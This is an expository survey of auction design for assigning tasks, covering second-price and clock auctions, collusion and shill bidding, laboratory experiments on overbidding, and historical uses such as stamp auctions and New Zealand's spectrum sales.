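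In a sale, the organiser could avoid this problem by tossing a coin to choose the winner. With two bidders, the winner's average value would be at least half the best possible value. Loiseau and colleagues point out that a coin toss gives no such guarantee when the aim is to minimise costs. In the example, the average cost would be 5.5 instead of 1, and if rebuilding cost 1,000, it would be 500.5.

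A buyer that knew Bob's cost was 10 could pay him exactly that for the job, which would leave him indifferent between lying and telling the truth. This solution fails if the condition of the house has even a small effect on Bob's own cost. Suppose rebuilding costs him 9 if the house is in good condition and 11 if it is in poor condition, and he should get the job only if the condition is poor. He will admit that it is poor only if the job pays at least 11 more than he would receive without it, and he will admit that it is good only if the job pays at most 9 more, so no payment makes him honest in both cases.

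*Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) identifies the general condition that this example violates. When two agents are tied for the lowest cost, a change in what one of them knows must affect its own cost more than the other's. Bob's information changes his own cost by 2 but Alice's by 99. If the condition does not hold, no auction can guarantee efficiency. Loiseau and colleagues study how to find the truthful rule that comes closest to the lowest cost in such cases. A computer can find this rule quickly for two agents. With four agents, the problem is NP-hard if the rule cannot use randomness, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

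If Dasgupta and Maskin's condition holds and there are only two bidders, the ordinary second-price auction can still be efficient. With three or more, it may not be, because a bid cannot reflect what another bidder knows. They show this with a sale, but the same problem can arise with a task. For example, if C has surveyed the ground for a drilling job and A and B have not, A's and B's bids cannot reflect what C learned.

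| Ground | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50 | 45 | 80 |
| Hard | 60 | 65 | 110 |

B should do the job if the ground is soft, and A should if it is hard. But A and B must submit sealed bids without knowing which it is. Whichever agent bids less wins in both cases, so the wrong agent wins in one of them.

Dasgupta and Maskin solve the problem by letting bidders make their bids depend on the others' costs. For example, A could bid 50 if C's cost is 80 and 60 if it is 110, while B bids 45 and 65 in those cases. The buyer looks for a set of costs consistent with all the bids. If C declares 80, B gets the job and receives 50. If C declares 110, A gets it and receives 65. In general, the winner receives the highest amount it could have bid and still won, allowing for any effect of its bid on the others' bids.

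The buyer does not need to know how the agents' costs are related, but the agents need some idea of it. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that this requirement is not too demanding. In a two-bidder auction, for example, a bidder that knows nothing about the relationship can submit a single fixed bid, and the result will be much like that of an ordinary second-price auction.

Honest bidding is an equilibrium in this auction but not a dominant strategy. If the ground is hard and C falsely declares 80, B gets the job, receives 50 and spends 65. C neither gains nor loses by lying, so B has to rely on C having no other reason to hurt it.

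A descending-clock auction could solve this problem without such complicated bids. If V is 120, C leaves at 110 when the ground is hard but stays until 80 when it is soft. A and B see when C leaves, so they learn about the ground while both are still in the auction. Dasgupta and Maskin cite earlier work by Maskin showing that open auctions for a single item are often efficient when bidders' valuations are related in this way.

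Both solutions require that a single number can summarize each agent's information. Suppose A knows the condition of the ground and the price of its own equipment. Its cost might be 60 because the ground is soft and its equipment is expensive, or because the ground is hard and its equipment is cheap. If B's cost is 50 on soft ground and 70 on hard ground, B should do the job in the first case and A in the second. But A's cost is the same in both cases, so any given declaration earns it the same profit in both, and no payment can give it a positive reason to reveal which case is true. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that no auction is efficient in general when agents have information of this kind, although in many cases their own auction does as well as the agents' incentives allow.

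### Agents that agree on their bids

In the original example, A, B and C have costs of 40, 55 and 70, V is 100, and the buyer pays A 55. If B agrees to bid above 70, C's bid sets the price and A receives 70. A and B can share the extra 15. If C joins them and also bids high, A receives the reserve price of 100 and the buyer gains nothing. A still does the task, so the total gain is still 60 and the collusion harms only the buyer. When agents collude over several tasks, they can also raise the true cost of the work.

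The second-price rule makes such a deal easy to sustain, because B cannot gain by breaking it. To win the task from A, B would have to bid below 40, and it would then receive 40 for work that costs it 55. If B bid 55, it would still lose and would only reduce A's payment. A can therefore pay B in advance, even a small amount, and B will have no reason to cheat.

In a first-price auction, A would have to raise its own bid to benefit from the deal. If A bid 69, B could bid 68, take the task and gain 13. If the agents know one another's costs, A would have bid about 54 without the deal, so the deal is worth about 15 to A. A would have to give B at least 13 of this to stop B from underbidding. In practice, A and B may not know each other's costs. Collusion is then harder under either rule, because they must first find out which of them should win.

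The buyer can limit the extra payment by setting a lower reserve price, but this risks leaving the task undone. With a reserve price of 60, the deal between A and B would raise the payment by only 5.

Vickrey also worried about deals made after the bids were opened. The official in charge and the winning bidder might show the runner-up the winning bid, pay the runner-up to keep quiet, and set the price by the third-best bid. In the example, A, B and the official would have 15 to share. Vickrey wrote that such corruption would be a serious disadvantage of the second-price method if a buyer could not prevent it.

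*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) proposes an alternative aimed mainly at long projects with uncertain results. Each candidate offers a contract stating what the candidate would receive or pay for every possible result. The buyer calculates its own worst outcome under each offer or combination of offers, and chooses the one whose worst outcome is best.

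For a single contractor, a natural offer is to take the full value of the result and give the buyer a fixed amount, b. In the earlier example with uncertain completion, agent 3 might offer the buyer 115. It would then receive 95 on success and pay 115 on failure. This is the same kind of contract as in SingleTask, except that the agent chooses the fixed amount, whereas in SingleTask the runner-up's declaration determines it. Choosing one contractor is therefore a first-price auction in b, and the contractor still bears all the risk.

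Csóka makes a stronger claim about collusion during the work than about collusion during the bidding. Under idealised assumptions, including risk neutrality, each honest participant is guaranteed an average gain that the others cannot reduce. These guarantees add up to the largest possible total, so a group cannot raise its own total at the expense of honest outsiders.

Csóka claims that agents gain nothing by hiding their cooperation when they bid. If the other agents' offers are fixed, only the cooperating group's best offer can affect the result, so the group could do just as well by bidding openly as a consortium. Csóka acknowledges that this does not stop agents from forming a consortium.

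For a single task, this property is no advantage over the second-price auction. If A and B bid openly as one firm, they would bid 40 and receive 70, the same as with a secret deal. The property matters when there are several tasks, because bidders who secretly coordinate in the generalised Vickrey auction can earn more than they would as an open consortium. The first-price rule is more resistant to collusion over a single task because B is tempted to undercut A.

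In return, the buyer gives up honesty as a dominant strategy and any general guarantee of choosing the best contractor. Csóka reports proofs that the mechanism is exactly efficient in two special cases, when competition is perfect and when agents know one another's initial information. Csóka also expects it to work reasonably well under moderate competition, but says this intuition is hard to turn into useful general theorems. For a simple task, a buyer that adopts the proposal is in effect choosing a first-price auction, with the same advantages and drawbacks.

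### A buyer that invents bids

The buyer can cheat as well. After opening bids of 40, 55 and 70, it could claim to have received another bid of 41. A would still get the task but be paid 41 instead of 55. Agents who expected this would add margins to their bids, as in a first-price auction, because bidding their true costs would earn them almost nothing.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. They also quote a trade newsletter's report that companies running online advertising auctions raised the minimum price after receiving the bids. Fear of such practices may help explain why second-price auctions are rare.

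Vickrey suggested several safeguards. The buyer should show the winner the second-best bid. To prevent the buyer from adding a bid at the last moment, a trustworthy third party should receive and certify all the bids, then give them to the buyer together. If an official runs the auction for a government or a large company, the buyer should publish the final terms so that a bidder can see whether the official has ignored its bid. Vickrey saw some advantage in announcing only the price, not the winning bid.

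The third party matters more than showing the bid, because a friendly firm could submit a real document with a fake price. The fake bid does much less harm if the firm has to submit it before anyone opens the other bids. A fake bid of 50 then works like a secret reserve price of 50, and each agent's best policy is still to bid its cost.

Akbarpour and Li ask what auctions can achieve without such a third party. In their model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately and may break the rules if no bidder can detect it. The auctioneer could fake a second bid of 41, because A would see the same thing if another agent had really bid 41. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit from breaking the rules undetected.

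"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" studies auctions that maximize the auctioneer's expected gain, assuming that bidders are symmetric, their valuations are private and independent, and only the winner pays or receives money. It proves that no such auction can be credible, use sealed bids and make honesty a dominant strategy all at once. The second-price auction is not credible. The first-price auction is credible, because the winner's own bid fixes the price, but bidding honestly is not an agent's best strategy. The clock auction is credible and gives agents a dominant strategy, but it needs several rounds of communication.

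The clock auction is credible because the buyer takes a risk if it pretends that a rival is still bidding. Suppose V is 100 and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the best reserve price is 50. If the second-last agent leaves at 40, the buyer can stop and gain 60. It could instead secretly keep lowering the price to 30, but the last agent would accept this price only three times in four. The buyer would gain 70 if the agent accepted and nothing if it left, for an average of 52.5, which is less than the 60 it gains by stopping at 40.

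This protection disappears if the buyer sets the reserve price at V to ensure efficiency. If the second-last agent leaves at 80, stopping there earns the buyer 20, while continuing down to 50 earns it 50 with probability 0.625, or 31.25 on average. The buyer would therefore want to use a fake bidder to restore the lower reserve price it had promised not to use.

Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) examine this conflict more generally in *Shill-Proof Auctions*. A shill is a fake bidder working for the organiser. They cite a study by Chen and colleagues that found nearly 10 per cent of bidders on eBay Motors were shills. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden assume that shills can see earlier bids, even when the auction appears simultaneous to real bidders. Under this assumption, an efficient auction cannot reliably remove the incentive to use shills if honest bidding is best and the auction does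 not depend on fine details of how valuations vary.

Komo and colleagues show that an efficient auction with public bids can avoid this problem by ending like a Dutch auction when there are no strong bidders. In procurement, the buyer could start at a price of 50. If any agents accepted, the price would fall until only one remained. If none accepted, the price would rise until one did or it reached V. A shill that accepted while the price was rising would end the auction and leave the buyer with nobody to do the task. However, an agent with a cost of 60 would wait for a higher price, so accepting at one's true cost is not the best strategy in this stage. Some fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney work similarly, but their prices move in the opposite directions because they are sales.

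Even a first-price auction may not be credible if the organiser's valuation is private. Suppose a buyer opens A's bid of 45 and then tells B that the reserve price is 44. B cannot detect the trick, because the buyer might place a low value on the task. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, prove that when a seller's cost is private, the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, but an open English auction can still achieve the best result credibly. The buyer in the example could rule out the trick by announcing the reserve price to everyone before receiving any bids.

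Cryptography can partly replace Vickrey's trustworthy third party. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes a design by Ferreira and Weinberg that combines sealed bids, honest bidding and credibility if valuations meet certain conditions. Bidders publish encrypted commitments to their bids on a blockchain and reveal the bids later. Chitra and colleagues extended the design to any public channel that reaches everyone.

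The buyer can still submit fake bids, but it must commit to them before it sees the real ones. To deter it from committing to many bids and revealing only the most useful one, the design requires a deposit for each bid, which the bidder loses if it does not reveal that bid. In the example with A, B and C, a deposit above 15 would also make it unprofitable for A to bribe B to withhold a bid that B had already committed to. The deposit would not stop them from agreeing on their bids before the auction began.

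## Laboratory experiments with human bidders

Experimenters use money to give each subject a cost or a value. A subject might read on a screen that the task costs 40. If the subject wins at a price of 55, the experimenter pays them the difference of 15, and if they lose, they get nothing. Nobody does any work, but the subject has the same reason to bid 40 as a contractor whose cost really was 40. In an experiment about a sale, the experimenter gives each subject a value and pays the winner that value minus the price. Since the experimenter knows every cost or value, they can easily check whether the bidder with the lowest cost or highest value won.

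These experiments test whether people who know their costs will bid them. Participants usually don't have to estimate their costs or decide whether to bid, and they usually can't collude. A mistake may cost a student only a few cents. A firm bidding for a large contract has more reason to think hard and can pay for advice, but it may bid too rarely to learn much from experience.

Most auction experiments concern sales. Standard theory treats procurement auctions as the reverse of sales, so bidding above value in a sale corresponds to bidding below cost in procurement. Either makes winning more likely but risks a loss.

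### Bids above value

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran auctions in which business and economics students at the University of Houston bid to buy an item. In each round, every subject received a new value, equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $28.30, and bid against 4 or 9 others. Subjects started with $10 to cover losses. After each round, they saw everyone's bids and values, without names.

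| Second-price bid compared with value | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Equal, to within 5 cents | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Above | 67.2% | 57.9% |

The subjects did respond to the rules. In first-price auctions, about nine bids in ten were below value. In third-price auctions, where bidders should in theory bid above value, more than eight in ten did. In second-price auctions, bids rose one for one with values, as they should, but subjects tended to bid a roughly fixed amount above their values.

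Attitudes to risk cannot explain the extra amount, because an honest bid is best for cautious and bold bidders alike. Kagel and Levin think the subjects did not see that honest bidding was their best strategy. To see this, they would have had to work out that bidding a little more changes the result only when winning loses money, which people do not seem to do naturally. A higher bid seems to have no downside, since it improves the chance of winning and somebody else's bid sets the price.

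Experience did little to correct this illusion. With five bidders, the winner lost money in about a quarter of auctions. Each subject won about one auction in five, and so lost money in only about one in twenty. Only 2 of 21 subjects bid exactly honestly throughout at least the last five rounds. Subjects who lost money did not suddenly start bidding honestly from then on. In an experiment that Cox, Roberson and Smith published in 1982, second-price bids had seemed to converge on values, but Kagel and Levin point out that its procedures prohibited bids above value.

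Overbidding sends the item to the wrong person only when the bidders' errors differ enough to change who bids highest. Suppose the two highest values are $20 and $18. If both bidders add $1, the first still wins but pays $19 instead of $18. If the first bids honestly and the second adds $3, the second wins and pays $20 for something worth $18 to them, and the total gain falls by $2.

Economists who later reanalysed the Houston data found that efficiency rose over the rounds, although bids above value stayed just as common. They attributed the improvement to subjects overbidding by more similar amounts. In an auction for a task, the equivalent would be agents continuing to bid below cost, but by more similar amounts. The buyer would then choose the lowest-cost agent more often, but the price would still not match the second-lowest cost.

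Experience in real markets may change the direction of bidding errors. In an experiment by Garratt, Walker and Wooders, people who had traded extensively on eBay also misstated their values, but they bid too little about as often as too much.

### When mistakes cost more

If people bid too much because mistakes cost them little, they should bid less when mistakes cost more. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, tested this at Ohio State University. They multiplied every loss by 0.1, 1 or 20, changing the multiplier twice during 60 auctions and telling the subjects each time. Someone who bids their true value never makes a loss, so the multiplier should not affect anyone who has understood the auction.

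Values lay between 0 and 100 experimental units, and in groups of three, 20 units were worth a dollar. A subject with a value of 50 who bids 50 against two rivals who also bid their values earns 4.2 units on average. Bidding 55 instead lowers average earnings by 0.13 units, or less than one cent. When the experimenters multiply losses by 20, the same overbid lowers average earnings by 2.7 units, or about 13 cents.

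In one set of sessions with groups of three, bids averaged 2.8 units above value under the normal rules. The excess rose to 7.5 when the experimenters cut losses to a tenth of their normal size, and fell to 1.1 when they multiplied losses by 20. The subjects changed their bids at once. They could hardly have learned this from earlier losses, because when losses were normal or reduced, they occurred in only 5.8 per cent of auctions and the median loss was ten cents.

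Georganas and colleagues conclude that subjects weigh the chance of winning against the chance of a loss, but too optimistically, and never notice that they have a dominant strategy. This gives some hope for auctions with high stakes, since bidders may bid almost honestly without understanding why honesty is best. But in the three sessions that began with the multiplier of 20, ten subjects went bankrupt, nine of them in the first ten rounds. Only two went bankrupt in the six sessions that began under the normal rules.

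### Open auctions

Subjects do much better in open ascending auctions than in sealed second-price auctions, even though in theory the two should give the same result. In an experiment published by Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Levin in 1987, subjects in the open auctions bid above their values for a few rounds and then settled on the right strategy, while subjects in the sealed auctions kept bidding above their values.

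EconPort, an economics website, gives two reasons why people overbid more in sealed auctions than in open ones. In an open auction, anyone who wins at a price above their own value loses money, whereas in a sealed auction someone who bids above their value and wins usually still makes a profit. The price in an open auction also rises in steps, so bidders can compare it with their value and see beforehand that they would lose money. Kagel and Levin add that the difference is evidence against the idea that people overbid because they enjoy winning, since they would have to enjoy it more when bids are sealed.

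In Harstad's *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* (2000), subjects who had first bid in open auctions bid closer to their true values in later sealed auctions, while earlier experience with sealed second-price auctions did not stop people from bidding too much. A buyer that needs sealed bids might therefore benefit from letting new agents practise in an open clock auction first.

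### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a precise account of why the open auction is easier. "Strategy-proof" is another term for truthful. Li calls a dominant strategy obvious if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any other strategy, with both results judged from the first point at which the two strategies would lead to different actions.

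Suppose V is 100 and agent A, whose cost is 40, is choosing between sealed bids of 40 and 50. If A bids 50, at best it gains 60, when its rivals all bid above 100. If A bids 40, at worst it loses the auction and gains nothing, so the honest bid fails Li's test. The honest bid is still dominant, but to see this A has to compare the two bids separately for each thing its rivals might do. If they bid above 100, for instance, a bid of 40 would also earn 60. Li calls this contingent reasoning, and several earlier experiments had found that people are bad at it.

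In a descending-clock auction, A never needs to reason this way, because it only has to compare the current price with its own cost of 40. When the price is 60, leaving earns A nothing, and A cannot lose money by staying if it plans to leave at 40. Once the price reaches 40, A cannot profit by staying longer.

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who cannot reason contingently could still recognise it as dominant. For a class of problems that includes choosing one of several suppliers, the mechanisms that give every participant such a strategy are all essentially clock auctions, although each participant may face a different price. Li also proves that an organiser can carry out the same assignments even if it can make only promises that the participant concerned could catch it breaking. A clock auction therefore suits agents that doubt either their own reasoning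 or the buyer.

Li tested the theory on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups took part in ten sealed second-price auctions, and the other half in ten ascending-clock auctions. Each subject's value was the sum of an amount between $10 and $110 shared by the whole group and a private amount between $0 and $20. Earlier comparisons had been very small. The 1987 experiment, for example, compared two groups using sealed bids with two using a clock.

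Both halves then took part in ten auctions with rules that nobody could have met before. The highest bidder won only if their bid exceeded the second-highest by more than a random amount of up to $3, and the winner paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. Bidding one's true value was still the best strategy. The table gives the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is the error in the price before the random amount is added.

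| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With random surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With random surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large. With honest bidding, the winner of a standard auction would make an average profit of about $4, which is half the error in the early sealed auctions. Bidders in sealed auctions improved with practice, but after five rounds they still did worse than bidders in clock auctions did at the start.

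Li found a similar gap in a task with no bidding. Four subjects divided four cash prizes in an order set by lot. When they took turns to pick a prize, 7 per cent of games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had followed the best strategy. When they submitted ranked lists and a computer picked for them, the figure was 36 per cent, although the best strategy was simply to list the prizes from largest to smallest. The most common mistake was to put the second-largest prize first. Higher stakes did not reduce these rates, which were 8 and 40 per cent in a one-off version with prizes of up to $15, twelve times the original amounts.

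### Which part of the clock helps?

The clock in Li's auctions let people bid step by step, gave them a picture of how the auction worked, and showed how many rivals were still in. According to standard theory, neither the picture nor the number of remaining rivals should matter to a bidder who knows its own value.

Researchers in Berlin later repeated the comparison with the same values and almost the same instructions, and closely reproduced Li's results. They also tested three intermediate formats. In two of them, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock auction in which they exited automatically at their bids. One version showed how many bidders remained and the other did not. Both fail Li's test because subjects must choose a single bid in advance. In the third format, which passes the test, subjects bid live on a clock but could not see how many rivals remained.

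In the rounds after the first three, watching a clock accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed bids to Li's full clock auction, and seeing rivals drop out while bidding accounted for almost 40 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent came from bidding live, the only one of these changes that makes honest bidding obvious in Li's sense. The researchers could not distinguish this last effect from chance.

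The theory fit the first-round results better, when average errors were 6 to 10 euros with live bidding and 12 to 15 euros without it. Most first-round bids were too low in every format. In the plain sealed auction, subjects then learned to bid too much, until about 40 per cent of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro. That share stayed below 20 per cent in every other format.

These findings weaken Li's explanation more than they weaken the practical case for clock auctions. A buyer that has to use sealed bids, perhaps because the agents cannot all be present at once, could replay the bids on a clock afterwards, but agents can learn from the replay only if they bid again. For a single contract with inexperienced bidders, live clock auctions have performed better than sealed bids.

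Experiments on other problems have also given mixed results. When people exchanged objects under four procedures, the only one that was obviously strategy-proof led to significantly better assignments. When people divided a limited supply, a new procedure that was also obviously strategy-proof brought no improvement.

### Experiments in which the subjects sell

The sales experiments suggest that agents competing for a task would understate their costs. Procurement experiments with sealed bids have found the opposite.

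In *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices*, Ehrhart and Ott (2019) gave each subject a good. A buyer wanted to obtain the good from one of three owners. The winner sold at the auction price, and the other two kept their goods and received what those goods were worth. A subject's cost was the value given up by selling. Ehrhart and Ott compare the subjects to vineyard owners who can sell their wine to a chain of shops or market it themselves.

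In one set of auctions, the three owners knew exactly what their goods were worth (212, 217 and 222 units). The price started at 350 and moved in steps of 5, so nobody could bid exactly their cost, and honest bidding would have produced a price of 215 or 220. With sealed bids, 21 of 36 subjects overstated their costs, 13 bid as theory predicts and 2 understated them. The average price was 235.8. Ehrhart and Ott report that Bernard found the same tendency to overstate costs in 2006.

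The usual explanations of the results from sales auctions do not easily explain overstated bids. People who enjoy winning, or who want to spite their rivals, should ask for less than their costs to win. Ehrhart and Ott suggest that a buying auction draws subjects' attention to the profit they hope to make from a sale. A subject with a cost of 212 may aim for a profit of 20 and bid about 232. In a descending-clock auction, the same subject would see the price fall below 232 and realise that a smaller profit is better than none. The prices partly support this explanation, averaging 220.4 with a descending clock and known costs.

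The direction of the error also matters for learning. An agent that understates its cost sometimes loses money and may notice. One that overstates its cost misses some profitable jobs but never loses money, so raising the penalty for losses, as Georganas and colleagues did, would give it no reason to lower its bid.

Inexperience may explain part of the contrast between buying and selling. Ehrhart and Ott's subjects each took part in only one auction, whereas the subjects who bid too much in sales had usually played many rounds. In Berlin, first-round bids in sales were mostly too low, which corresponds to overstating a cost in a buying auction. In a one-off sealed sale that Ehrhart and Ott also ran, with goods of uncertain value, 27 of 36 bids were below the good's average value. First-time bidders may leave themselves a margin whether they are buying or selling. Running buying and selling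 auctions with the same number of rounds would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Naming a leader

Ehrhart and Ott mainly wanted to know whether the form of a second-price auction could lower the price. To test this, they made the goods' values uncertain. One owner's good, for example, was equally likely to be worth any whole number from 112 to 312. The average values were again 212, 217 and 222. Twelve groups used each of four formats.

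| Format | Mean price | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | 235.0 | 230 |
| Descending clock | 225.4 | 217.5 |
| Clock, with a leader drawn at random at each price | 205.4 | 205 |
| Clock, with the first to accept each price as leader | 203.8 | 210 |

The leader was the subject who would win if nobody else accepted the next price. In theory all four formats should have given the same result, but the mean price fell by 13 per cent from the first format to the last. The largest drop came when the experimenters began naming a leader. How they chose the leader made no significant difference.

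Ehrhart and Ott attribute the decline to a shift in the point from which people judge gains and losses. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. For example, an owner might want 230 to part with a good but be willing to pay only 200 for it. In a sealed auction, the owner still thinks of the good as theirs and bids 230. In a clock auction, as the price falls and the sale seems closer, the owner may start to think of the good as already sold. They then consider how much money they would give up to keep it, which is closer to 200. Naming a leader makes the sale seem even closer.

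This account requires bidders to be uncertain about a good's value. Someone who knows that a good will pay out exactly 212 is exchanging one sum of money for another, and earlier experiments had found no gap between buying and selling prices in such cases. The gap is well established for lottery tickets, whose worth is uncertain. Real agents often face such uncertainty too. For example, a vineyard owner doesn't know what the vineyard's wine would fetch elsewhere.

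The one-off sale supports the account. Sealed bids to buy the uncertain goods averaged 28.5 below the goods' average value, while sealed bids to sell them averaged 20.8 above it. Risk aversion can't explain this gap, because it would push both kinds of bid below the average value.

The 13 per cent fall probably has more than one cause, though. When costs were certain, and the reference point should not have mattered, the mean price still fell from 235.8 with sealed bids to 217.1 on a clock with the fastest bidder as leader. Some of the decline in the main auctions may therefore have occurred because a clock discourages bidders from aiming for a target profit. The drop from the plain clock to the clocks with a leader is better evidence for the shift in perspective, but it is not conclusive. Each format produced only twelve prices, and the drop was significant only at the 10 per cent level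 after Ehrhart and Ott corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some of the buyer's saving came at the expense of agents who asked for too little. If the subjects had cared only about average profit, the price would have been 215 or 220. With the fastest bidder as leader, seven of the twelve auctions ended below 215 and one ended above 220. Ehrhart and Ott advise bidders to work out before an auction both what they would demand to give up the good and what they would pay to keep it. The stakes were small, since the whole difference of 31 units was worth about €1.56.

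The experiment is a weak test of efficiency because the average values were so close together. The owner whose good had the lowest average value won 18 of the 48 auctions, barely more than the 16 expected from a random draw. These figures are not an exact count of mistakes, because a risk-averse owner could reasonably have accepted a lower price than an owner whose good was worth slightly less on average.

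### Agents with unequal costs

In many markets, some agents usually have lower costs than others because of their location or size. *An Experimental Investigation of Procurement Auctions with Asymmetric Sellers* compares first-price and second-price auctions in this setting, with different numbers and types of bidders. The first-price auctions had lower prices for every combination of bidders. In theory, either rule can be cheaper when agents differ, so this result alone does not contradict the theory.

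The first-price auctions were at least as efficient as the second-price ones, although in theory the second-price rule has the advantage. That advantage depends on agents bidding their true costs, or at least misstating them by similar amounts. In the first-price auctions, agents with costs near the bottom of their range also bid lower than theory predicts. Such bids would reduce the price and make these agents more likely to win.

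Adding a third bidder helped the buyer only if that bidder was a low-cost type. This was partly because bidders reacted to their rivals' types in ways that theory does not predict.

The price rule can affect what the organiser earns even when bidders are similar. With five bidders, Kagel and Levin's first-price sales raised significantly more money than their second-price sales, even though subjects tended to bid too much in the second-price sales. With ten bidders, the difference was not significant. If the five-bidder result held in procurement, the buyer would pay less in a first-price auction.

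## Second-price rules in real markets

In real markets, researchers cannot see the agents' costs, so they must judge efficiency from indirect signs, such as how well the winner does the work. They can more easily find out who has used the second-price rule, what prices it led to and why some organisers gave it up. Most of this evidence comes from sales rather than task assignments.

### Stamp auctions

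Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, found that American stamp dealers had been holding sealed second-price auctions since at least 1893. Economists had long believed that nobody used one before Vickrey described the format in 1961.

The dealers arrived at the rule by combining two older practices. Most stamp auctions in the 1870s were open, but collectors who could not attend could send in the highest price they were willing to pay. The New York dealer William P. Brown explained in 1878 that if two collectors sent bids of 20 and 25 cents, the auctioneer would start at 21 cents and sell to the higher bidder at that price unless somebody in the room offered more. Around the same time, dealers in small towns began to hold sales entirely by post, in which the winner paid their own bid.

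In 1893, the firm Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, announced a postal sale in which each winner would pay between 1 and 10 cents more than the second-highest bid. Brown adopted the same rule in 1897. In his catalogue's example, a lot attracted offers of $1.60, $2 and $10. The highest bidder would get it for $2.10, which Brown described as the lowest price that bidder could have won at if all the competitors had been present. Vickrey later gave the same reason for expecting sealed second-price auctions and open auctions to have the same result.

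Most mail-bid stamp auctions have used the second-price rule since the 1930s. Herbert Trenchard, a collector who owns nearly 100,000 stamp auction catalogues, gave Lucking-Reiley an estimate that at least several hundred firms had used the rule before 1961.

The catalogues show that small businesses could run such auctions and explain them to customers, but not whether the customers bid honestly. Trenchard did not always do so. He sent bids only to firms he trusted, and even then he bid cautiously because he worried that a very high bid would make the auctioneer look at the stamp again, notice what Trenchard had noticed and withdraw it from sale.

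### New Zealand's radio spectrum

In 1990, New Zealand's government used sealed second-price auctions to sell rights to use radio frequencies. It set no reserve prices, and some rights attracted only one serious bidder. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* gives two examples from a 1994 article by the economist John McMillan. In one, the winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid the second-highest bid, NZ$6. In the other, the winner bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

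The New Zealand government raised far less than it had forecast. An article on Milgrom's Nobel Prize on the economics website VoxEU describes the problems with the early spectrum sales in New Zealand and Australia as partly political, because governments had to worry about how the results looked. Anyone comparing the two figures could conclude that the New Zealand government had given away almost NZ$7 million.

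In a first-price auction, however, the firm would have bid less, perhaps only just above NZ$5,000 if it had known how weak the competition was. A reserve price would have helped much more. With a reserve of NZ$1 million, an honest bidder who valued the rights at NZ$7 million would have paid NZ$1 million, though less valuable rights might have gone unsold.

These extreme cases also give a misleading picture of the sales as a whole. Crandall (1998) found that, after adjusting for population, the prices of New Zealand's rights for mobile telephone services were very similar to those in later American auctions, in which bidders raised their offers openly over many rounds. Many of the New Zealand rights were still unused several years later, which could mean that the wrong bidders had won them or that there was little demand for those frequencies.

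New Zealand later changed to open auctions and held the first in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. Other badly designed rules also caused embarrassment. McAfee describes an Australian sale in which the price fell from an initial winning bid of A$212 million to a final A$117 million because bidders could withdraw without penalty.

### Why sealed second-price tenders are rare

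Buyers rarely award contracts by sealed second-price tender. Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn asked why in a 1990 article. According to Lucking-Reiley, they suggested that bidders may expect the auctioneer to cheat and may not want to reveal their true valuations to people they will deal with later.

Lucking-Reiley found evidence of cheating in the stamp trade. Jeff Purser, the Connecticut auctioneer whose confession Akbarpour and Li quote, had gone into business determined not to cheat. He told Lucking-Reiley that he overcharged his elderly customer because a bank loan was due the next day. His wife, who ran the firm with him, suggested changing the published rules to say that winners would pay just above the second-highest bid "unless we need the money". Purser corrected the invoices and decided to leave the business.

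The temptation to invent bids depends on how much of the price the organiser keeps. If a fake bid raises a stamp's price by $100, an auctioneer who earns a typical commission gains about $25, while a dealer who owns the stamp gains all $100. A buyer auctioning a task is in the dealer's position, because it keeps everything it saves by inventing a low bid. Still, stamp auctions held by mail have used the second-price rule for more than a century, so distrust does not always prevent its use. But a buyer with a single contract to award may not have a reputation to protect, unlike a dealer who sells to the same collectors every year.

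The second reason matters most when the winner has to negotiate with others before it can do the work. Suppose agent A bids its true cost of 40 and receives 55. If A's workers learn both figures, they know that A expects a profit of 15 and may demand higher wages. A might therefore prefer to bid 50, which would still beat B's bid of 55 but make A's profit look like 5. If B's cost were 45, however, A would lose the task and the work would cost 5 more. A first-price bid hides the agent's profit because it already includes a margin, and a clock auction never reveals how low the winner would have gone.

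Vickrey suggested showing the winner the second-best bid and keeping the winning bid secret, which would address both fears. In its early years, eBay went further by publishing the losing bidders' maximum bids and e-mail addresses. If a buyer of tasks did this, it would reveal the costs of losers who might want to bid for other contracts.

Ausubel and Milgrom put more emphasis on low revenue. In their spectrum example, one bidder values two licences together at $2 billion. If the other two bidders each value a single licence at $2 billion, they win and pay nothing in the generalised Vickrey auction, even without colluding. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this problem serious enough to rule out the design for most practical purposes. They don't think complexity alone explains its rarity, because Chile has bought school milk and London has bought bus services through other auctions that allow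 bids on combinations.

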